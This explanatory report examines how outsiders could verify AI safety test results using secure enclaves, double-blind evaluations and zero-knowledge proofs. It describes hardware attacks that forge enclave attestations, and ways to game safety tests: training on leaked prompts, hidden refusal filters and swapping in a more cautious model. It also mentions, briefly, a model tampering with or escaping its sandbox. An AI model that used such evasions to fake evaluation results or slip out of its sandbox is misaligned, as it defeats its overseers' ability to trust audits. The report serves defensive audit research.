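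For their prototype the researchers chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They compressed it to 4 bits per weight and ran it in an AWS Nitro enclave. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. One tested general knowledge, one asked for summaries, and one, ToxicChat, contained messages that might provoke toxic replies. The researchers repeated the tests without an enclave, both on CPUs and on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models:

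| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

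The paper's introduction puts the cost of the prototype at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares a CPU without an enclave ($2.61) to the GPU ($0.12). With the enclave, the cost was $5.80, or about 48 times that of the GPU. Most of that came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only 10% compared with the same number of ordinary cores, and it doubled the cost mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine.

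If all 500 answers to the ToxicChat prompts had reached the 256-token limit, the test would have taken about 19 hours and cost $7.40 in the enclave, compared with 11 minutes and 15 cents on the GPU. A developer could easily afford this for one test of a small model. But frontier system cards report many tests of far larger models, and some of those tests involve long tasks. Running them all at the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second would be impractical.

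### Why a test of a compressed copy is weaker evidence

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could release the full model and use the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. But the prepare protocol shows only that the enclave produced the compressed weights by running a known compression program on the full weights. It doesn't show that the two models give the same answers. Rounding changes the weights slightly, and the only way to learn how this affects behaviour is to test both versions.

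On the general-knowledge test, for example, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the GPU run also used a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Chance also plays a part, as the same 4-bit model scored from 48.6% to 52.6% in its three CPU runs.

The toxicity results look more reassuring but are imprecise. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the researchers counted 10 toxic answers out of 500 from a 2-bit version, 12 from a 4-bit version and 11 from an 8-bit version. A count of 12 in 500 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%, so one version could be twice as toxic as another without the difference showing up in the test. The totals also don't show which prompts led to toxic answers, and the 4-bit version's 12 failures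 might have few prompts in common with the 8-bit version's 11.

Compression can even make a model look safer by making it less capable. The 2-bit version lost much of its accuracy on the general-knowledge test because it often gave answers that the harness couldn't parse, and a model that produces gibberish is unlikely to write a coherent insult. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a weapon, because the full model might succeed at a task that the compressed model fails. The safest course is to run the attested test on the weights that the developer will actually release, which for a large model requires an enclave that includes GPUs.

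### What confidential GPUs cost in 2026

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the enclave from the CPU to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version of their system on such chips might cost as little as five times the normal price. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a much smaller overhead on a machine with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same hardware and disks. With well-configured software, the protected runs produced about 1% to 3% fewer tokens per second.

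The largest part of their study used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. In confidential mode, it ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. A smaller model on unpatched standard serving software ran 34% to 39% slower, because confidential mode made the GPU pause at every step while a small piece of data travelled back to the CPU. Patches that moved this transfer into the background cut the slowdown on a single GPU to below 1%.

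The GPU computes at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from moving data. Each instruction that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and the encrypted links between GPUs carry roughly 10% to 18% less data. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read a prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. Eight GPUs slowed by 14% for answers of 256 tokens and by about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. A test for harmful answers may collect many brief refusals, so its slowdown could be closer to 14%. Even then, a test that normally takes an hour would take only about ten minutes longer.

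Training overhead was 10% to 13% on the same machine, and 24% with one low-precision number format. Loading a model into the GPUs was also much slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. A 500-gigabyte model would take more than two minutes to load instead of about ten seconds, but a developer only has to load it once per test.

Results on the previous generation of chips are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21% longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and 27% to 30% longer with a 30-billion-parameter one. Those tests used a single GPU and measured delay rather than total output, so the newer chip may not account for the whole difference.

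For very large models, the main limit is how much fits in a single machine. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs on both sides, encrypted along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower this is. Their eight GPUs had about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,460 gigabytes in total. A model that fits in this space, along with its working data, can run in one confidential machine with little slowdown. A developer with a larger model would have to accept an unknown slowdown or test a compressed copy, with the weaknesses described above. Developers of frontier models rarely publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how many are affected. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves could eventually remove the detour through the CPUs, but the hardware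 and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not support it.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports a similarly small overhead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long the attestation itself takes. They also assumed that the hardware is secure, which an auditor can't do.

### Trusting the chip maker

For Schnabl and colleagues, the root of trust was Amazon, which supplied the enclave technology and owned the computers. The Blackwell machine has two roots of trust, Intel and NVIDIA. Intel's keys support the CPU's report, which covers the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's report covers the GPU. An auditor has to check both reports, but could not tell from them whether either company had certified a false key, for example under government pressure.

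One precaution is to repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the test result more trustworthy, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model's weights or the auditor's prompts.

Chip makers can also make mistakes that let attackers steal the keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Software updates can fix some such flaws, but the flaws exploited by the attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025 are harder to fix.

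### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Someone with access to a server can attack its enclaves by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. Three such attacks became public within about a month. They contradict a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the policy research organisation RAND repeats in its guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

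Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to interfere with memory traffic and reach data that the enclave should protect. It works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. The attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff might have.

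WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic. The researchers used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestations from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. An attacker with that key can sign any SGX report (The Hacker News, 2025). In the example of the 500 prompts, a developer with a stolen key could write a report with the right measurements, the auditor's nonce and a score of 8, then sign it without running the model.

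Battering RAM and WireTap affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Much of the WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, the current type, and to newer enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team obtained keys from up-to-date Intel machines and could then forge reports for both SGX and TDX. The team also extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's latest SEV-SNP. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but the team built its own for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and thinks hobbyists could do the same.

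They also got past the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking the GPUs themselves. With a forged Intel report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. An AI program then passed the checks while running without any protection. The same pairing of TDX and NVIDIA hardware performed well in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. Their machine used a CPU from Intel's Xeon 6 family, which is among the platforms listed in Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025).

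The common weakness is a compromise in how server chips encrypt memory. Under the same key, identical data at the same address produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise the repetition. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection when it raised the limit to a terabyte. Even the compressed 8-billion-parameter model from the Cambridge prototype, at roughly 4 gigabytes, would have been far too big for the older design.

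### What the makers replied

Intel didn't dispute the findings. It responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an optional integrity mode, available on newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position when TEE.fail appeared a few weeks later. SecurityWeek reports that AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

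A software update wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for enclaves, concludes that waiting for a robust fix in new hardware isn't realistic either.

The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents an enclave from a large cloud company can expect the company to guard its buildings. In a safety audit, however, the developer's honesty is in question, and the developer may own the data centre. It would then have unlimited physical access to the hardware and could easily afford a thousand-dollar attack.

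Attestation still makes lying harder in these conditions. One person can falsify an unattested result in a second by typing 8 instead of 80, but forging an attestation report takes skilled engineers, who would know about the forgery and might later reveal it. Attestation also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version of a model. But to guard against a determined developer, an auditor has to control access to the machine as well as check its signature.

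Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the owner protects the hardware, and notes that owners can prove which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some blockchain projects had begun to adopt. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter one is to accept reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places, which would make a key stolen from any other processor useless.

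An auditor could apply the same rule by choosing a machine in a building that the developer doesn't control, inspecting it, and recording its processor's certificate before the test. A cloud company's data centre would be the obvious place. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models or have invested in companies that do, so the auditor would also have to check whether the building's owner has a stake in the result.

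## Can a secret test be run on a secret model?

An outside evaluator usually needs to keep its test prompts secret. If it sends them through the developer's API, the interface that customers' programs use, the developer can read them and could train later models on them, on purpose or by accident. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights to test elsewhere, but if the weights leaked, the developer could lose an enormous investment and others could obtain a potentially dangerous technology.

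Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, write that evaluators with close ties to a developer sometimes get its weights, for example to study a model's internal workings. They know of no developer that has given an outsider frontier weights just to keep a test secret. Their solution is a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts. The usual alternative is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether it keeps that promise.

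### How much a leaked test can raise a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of leaks. It examines four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same tests with their official answers, in one case reproducing a typo. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9% for a DeepSeek model.

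When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided that problem by controlling which tasks a model had seen. The experiment used 2,048 new multiple-choice programming tasks, each depending on an invented fact that no model could work out. Singh fine-tuned one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, so for every task, one copy had been trained on its fact and the other had not. Across two models and two programming languages, training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the score for guessing. Nearly all of the gain remained when Singh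 reworded the tasks.

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. None of the standard filters they tried caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They then fine-tuned models on data with a realistic share of such duplicates, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, rose by 10 to 11 points even on questions with no duplicate in the data.

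*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower effect. The researchers trained small models from scratch on data that contained up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies barely raised scores and about 100 raised them sharply, but the gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems. However, their largest model had only 344 million parameters. Larger models that can already reason about a problem may learn more from seeing it than its exact wording, which would explain why the gains persisted after rewording in the other two experiments.

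These studies measured ability, not safety, and none found a developer training on prompts that an evaluator had sent in confidence. The risk could be greater for safety tests, because a developer can train a model to refuse particular requests. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful answers to the 500 prompts. After training on refusals to those prompts and similar ones, it might give only 8 while still helping with other harmful requests as often as before. Spiesberger and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ability, where the gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests.

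### Two users, one enclave

A double-blind evaluation uses a secure enclave, as the Cambridge prototype does, to hide two organisations' data from each other and from the cloud provider.

Trask and colleagues explain this with the millionaires' problem from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short open-source program that compares two numbers, and send their figures only after remote attestation confirms that the enclave is running this program.

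In a safety test, the weights and the prompts take the place of the two numbers. But each side must also supply code, and that code may contain trade secrets. An evaluator who can't read the code that runs the model can't tell whether it also copies the prompts to the developer.

The proposed answer is to restrict what hidden code can do. Code for running a language model consists largely of mathematical operations from public libraries such as PyTorch. A single operation, such as adding two tables of numbers, reveals nothing about the model, and the secret lies in how the developer combines them. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list excludes any function that could send data over a network or save it somewhere from which it could leave the enclave. In an invented example, the evaluator might see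 this:

```
def answer(prompt):
    x = tokenise(prompt)
    [300 lines hidden; functions called: add, matmul, softmax]
    return detokenise(x)
```

A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines, and the evaluator receives an attestation that those lines call only approved functions. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way, but that code needs a stricter list of approved functions. The evaluator usually receives the results, so hidden scoring code could leak the weights by writing them into the output.

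OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops syft-restrict and PySyft, the software that coordinates the process. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs and several other privacy techniques that OpenMined's infrastructure can use, but for double-blind evaluation it has relied on enclaves. A test with the 500 prompts would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run the test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it only one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
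2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digest of its software and compares it with the expected value.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or made-up prompts, for the other to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the attestation for the hidden parts, and approves it.
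6. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved, and sends the result to the recipients they chose in advance.

Models often repeat part of a question in their answers, so a developer that received all 500 answers could work out many of the prompts.

The approved list stops hidden code from leaking the prompts, but it doesn't show that the code runs the model faithfully. A developer could build an extra filter entirely from approved operations and use it to turn harmful answers into refusals during the test. To rule this out, the evaluator would need evidence that the developer uses the same code to serve customers.

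### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used secret material. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The team did not try to hide the model's architecture.

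Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants wanted a simpler way to see that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser. The trial showed that the software worked, but not that two organisations would trust it with anything valuable.

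Google DeepMind announced that step on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test of one of Google's own models by two outside evaluators. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation led by Miles Brundage, who was also the lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The other was the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The pilot differed from the 2024 trial in several ways:

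| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Reserved AILuminate prompts; a separate private set from Singapore |
| Evaluator | UK AI Security Institute | AVERI; Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 GPU, AMD processor | One NVIDIA H100 GPU, Intel processor |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
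| Published results | Time taken | None |

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that covers 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve so it can replace the ones in use. AVERI's test used reserve prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Google loaded the model's uncompressed weights into an enclave in Confidential Space, its service for this kind of shared computation.

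AVERI encrypted the prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The Singapore institute ran its evaluation after AVERI's, with prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google did not see either evaluator's prompts or the answers to them.

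If that is right, both sets of prompts can be reused. If the test had been run through Google's API, a cautious evaluator would have had to treat them as exposed.

### When the cloud provider owns the model

Trask and colleagues concede that the pilot fell short of their design in three ways:

- **Hidden code:** Gemini's code used some of Google's proprietary functions, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict all of it to an approved list. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
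- **Builds:** Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy.
- **Attestation:** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The method's most original part, the approved list for hidden code, was therefore only partly in use. The concessions also weaken the main argument for trusting an enclave, which is that a cloud provider could read its customers' data only by colluding with the chip maker. That is reassuring if the provider has no interest in the data, but in this pilot Google owned both the cloud and the model, so AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the company that ran the machine.

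The argument could still have held if AVERI had been able to check all the software and had received its attestation directly from Intel and NVIDIA. To cheat, Google would then have needed those companies' help or a physical attack on its own machines, of the kind researchers demonstrated in 2025. As it was, Google could in principle have cheated on its own in software, by hiding a copying function in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, altering the operating system, or having its own service approve a false report.

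There is no sign that Google did any of this, and being caught would probably have hurt it far more than having the prompts would have helped. But Isaac and colleagues overstate the case when they say that Google can "cryptographically verify" that each side's secrets stay private. Google made it much harder for its own staff to see the prompts, and gave AVERI partial evidence that they hadn't seen them.

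Google took much less risk than the evaluators. The weights were well protected from AVERI, which had no physical access to the machine. If the test had run in another company's data centre, AVERI would have depended less on Google, but Google would have had to trust that company with its weights. An easier improvement would be for an independent organisation to run the attestation service. Anyone can run such a service, according to the write-up of the 2024 trial, though users still have to trust whoever does.

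The partners also have ties to one another. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding. MINT Research quotes Brundage as saying that AVERI took no compensation for the work. It also reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

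### What outsiders learned about Gemini

Outsiders learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is, because the technical report contains no scores. A system card could cite a double-blind test to support a claim such as 8 harmful answers in 500, but only if the evaluator were free to publish or confirm the number.

The model had also been generally available since July 2025, so anyone could send it prompts, though its weights were still secret. Testing a model before release would be harder, since the developer may still be changing it and the evaluator may have only a few days to negotiate access and review code.

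The report also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones that served Google's customers. AVERI could have confirmed that a model with a particular digest produced the answers, but it would have needed a trustworthy digest of the public model to compare with that one. Without such a comparison, a developer could load a more cautious version of the model for the test.

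The report's claim that the enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the pilot. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review had become the main burden, but don't say how long these took.

Secrecy also makes the test harder to judge. MLCommons warned that a good result on an early version of its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. It added that its prompts were artificial and that results varied considerably with the choice of prompts. Readers who can't see the prompts have to trust the evaluator to choose them well and grade the answers fairly. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing a commitment to its prompts before the test and revealing them after retiring them, so that others could judge their relevance.

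### Larger models and more dangerous tests

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the largest models. Trask and colleagues plan to move to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them. Enclaves can already span eight GPUs in one machine, as they did in Asad and Grunseid's tests, but traffic between machines is still an obstacle. The 2024 team also warned that the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design.

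Trask and colleagues intend to revisit the problems with proprietary code and reproducible builds, and to hide a model's architecture from evaluators. They would eventually like evaluators to be able to check just something like a browser's lock icon instead of comparing digests and keys.

They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of advanced hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the digest would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But attestation measures software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring throughout the test to catch a model that changed a program already in memory.

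## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the hardware?

An auditor who accepts a report from a secure enclave has to trust the chip maker's keys and whoever guards the machine. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting either. It is a file that lets anyone check that a computer ran a computation correctly, without revealing the computation's secret inputs. The developer can produce the proof in its own data centre, on hardware nobody has inspected, and a false result still won't pass the check. Producing a proof takes so much computing that in 2024 a full safety test of a language model was impractical. By November 2026, a single GPU could produce proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, though with restrictions that matter for safety tests.

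### What the developer proves

For the test of 500 prompts, the developer would prove a statement like this:

*The developer knows weights W with digest H(W). Run on prompts x₁ to x₅₀₀, they give answers y₁ to y₅₀₀, and the scoring rule counts 8 of those answers as harmful.*

The digest, the scoring rule and the number 8 are public. The weights stay secret, and the developer can choose whether to publish the answers.

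To make the proof, the developer's software writes every step of the model's run as an equation between whole numbers. If a step multiplies a weight w by an input a and adds b, the equation is c = w × a + b. The software then encodes all the values as polynomials and commits to them. If the developer has changed a harmful answer into a refusal, at least one equation is false, and two polynomials that should be equal are different. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a verifier who compares them at one point chosen at random from an enormous set will almost certainly find that they differ.

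The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the software derives the random points by hashing everything the developer has committed to so far, which stops the developer from choosing convenient ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws its points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, and reports a calculated error of 2⁻¹⁰³, so a developer would need an unrealistic number of attempts to get a false proof accepted. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values with random numbers, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights from the points it checks.

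### From a model to a bundle of proofs

South and colleagues built the first complete system for proving evaluations of many kinds of model. They used EZKL, a toolkit whose makers co-wrote the paper. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer exports the model to ONNX, a standard file format, and EZKL translates its operations into a circuit, the list of equations that a valid run must satisfy.
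2. EZKL generates a large proving key, which the developer keeps, and a small verification key, which the developer publishes.
3. The developer runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and saves each input and output in a file called a witness.
4. For each witness, EZKL uses the proving key and the secret weights to compute a proof, which includes the output and H(W).
5. The developer combines the proofs into one attestation.
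6. A reader checks the proofs with the verification key and confirms that H(W) is the same in all of them.

The circuit gives away the model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer, even though the weights stay secret.

The simplest attestation in step 5 is a bundle of all the proofs and outputs. Readers can use it to compute other statistics, such as the accuracy for each demographic group. But competitors could train a copycat model on the outputs, and in a safety test the 8 harmful answers might be dangerous to publish. The alternative is a further circuit that checks the 500 proofs, applies the scoring rule and reveals only H(W) and the score. This takes more computing, somebody has to audit the scoring code, and readers can't judge whether the other 492 answers were really harmless. A developer could compromise by publishing the score and showing the answers to an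 auditor in confidence.

### The state of the method in 2024

South and colleagues tried their system on small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one inference | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
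| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of operations in a run, because each operation adds equations to the circuit. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but performs four times as many operations. South and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear, although nanoGPT had less than five times as many equations and took 20 times as long to prove. Part of the difference arises because EZKL rounds the circuit size up to the next power of two.

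Memory was a tighter limit than proving time, because the proving key has to fit in memory. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that on a 64-gigabyte machine, EZKL could not prove a transformer layer wider than 512 numbers, and every version of GPT-2 is wider than that. NanoZK divides the model and proves it one layer at a time.

A language model also has to run once for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and EZKL needed a separate proof for every run. If the 500 answers had 256 tokens each, the developer would need 128,000 proofs. At the proving speed for nanoGPT, that would take one machine about 11 years, and nanoGPT is far too weak to give useful answers.

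### Predict, then prove

Running the model and saving the witness take very little time, and the proof can come later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". A developer could run the 500 prompts on Monday, publish the score, and deliver the proofs when they are ready. Since the witnesses already contain every token, many machines can work on the proofs in parallel, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

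Proving only a random sample of the answers reduces the computation needed. The developer first commits to all 500 answers by publishing H(A), and the auditor then picks some at random for the developer to prove. Suppose the developer had replaced 72 harmful answers with harmless text, cutting the number of harmful answers from 80 to 8. Proving 50 of the 500 answers would take a tenth of the computation of proving them all, and the chance of missing all 72 forgeries would be about 1 in 3,700. If the developer had changed only three answers, the same challenge would have just a 27% chance of catching it.

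### Proving language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built proof systems specifically for language models, and the cost has fallen dramatically. The systems below ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough comparison:

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 803 s per pass |
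| ZKTorch, 2025 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 s per token |
| DeepProve, as tested in 2026 | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 526 s for 16 tokens |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

The figures for zkLLM and ZKTorch come from *DiFR* (2025), which reports that zkLLM needed another 986 seconds to generate commitments. zkLLM's proofs are small. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proof of 183 kilobytes that took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to verify. ZKTorch, from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, took about as long per token as EZKL had with nanoGPT, but on a model 28,000 times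 larger.

DeepProve's proving time is for 32 CPU threads, according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). With the smaller versions of GPT-2, increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by a factor of only about 1.8. *DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate pass for every token. Newer systems avoid these separate passes. After the answer has been generated, a transformer can process the whole text in one pass and compute its prediction at every position, so one proof can cover the prompt and the complete answer.

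Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, works this way. It ran on a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, and Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. Longer texts take more time per token to prove because the computation for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove one text of 16,384 tokens as to prove four texts of 4,096.

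Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve moves the weights through the GPU in pieces, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in the GPU's memory at once. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to verify on 24 CPU threads.

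VerInf's time in the table comes from Anthropic's report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Another company, Attestable, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls these alpha results. Sable's and FlashProve's developers also took their own measurements, but they have released their code, so others can repeat them.

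In May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen of Kang's group told the workshop on AI assurance how quickly the gap was closing. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible "in coming years".

### What the 500-prompt test would take today

If each prompt and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, the longest text FlashProve can handle, the 500 proofs would take about 78 minutes on one H100, compared with about ten months at VerInf's speed. The developer would first have to spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, but one commitment covers up to about 16 million requests to the same model.

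The proofs would total 9.4 GB. An auditor checking them one at a time on 24 threads would need about 2.4 hours, longer than the 78 minutes the developer took to make them. Checking many proofs in parallel would be faster, since each takes only 21 seconds to verify on a single thread. The 78-minute figure depends on making proofs in batches of 24. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way to check answers, cites 58.8 seconds for a single FlashProve proof, so making 500 one at a time would take just over eight hours.

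Sable can handle longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 500 texts of 4,096 tokens, four at a time, would take about nine hours and cost about $22. However, the model would be much smaller, and its weights would have to be public. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights.

Any company that can train a frontier model can afford this, but proofs still add far more computing time than enclaves. Help Net Security gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the normal GPU time, and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with the 1% to 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential GPUs. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because FlashProve's baseline is the time a model takes to read text. Writing is slower, so the overhead would be lower for a test with long answers. In Solberg's tests on ordinary software,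 a model read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds and then needed about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more.

The limit on how many tokens a proof can cover is a bigger obstacle than cost. Frontier models often reason at length before they answer, and tests of AI agents can involve hours of work with other software. A proof that covers 1,024 tokens can't support a claim about how often a model escapes from a sandbox in such tests.

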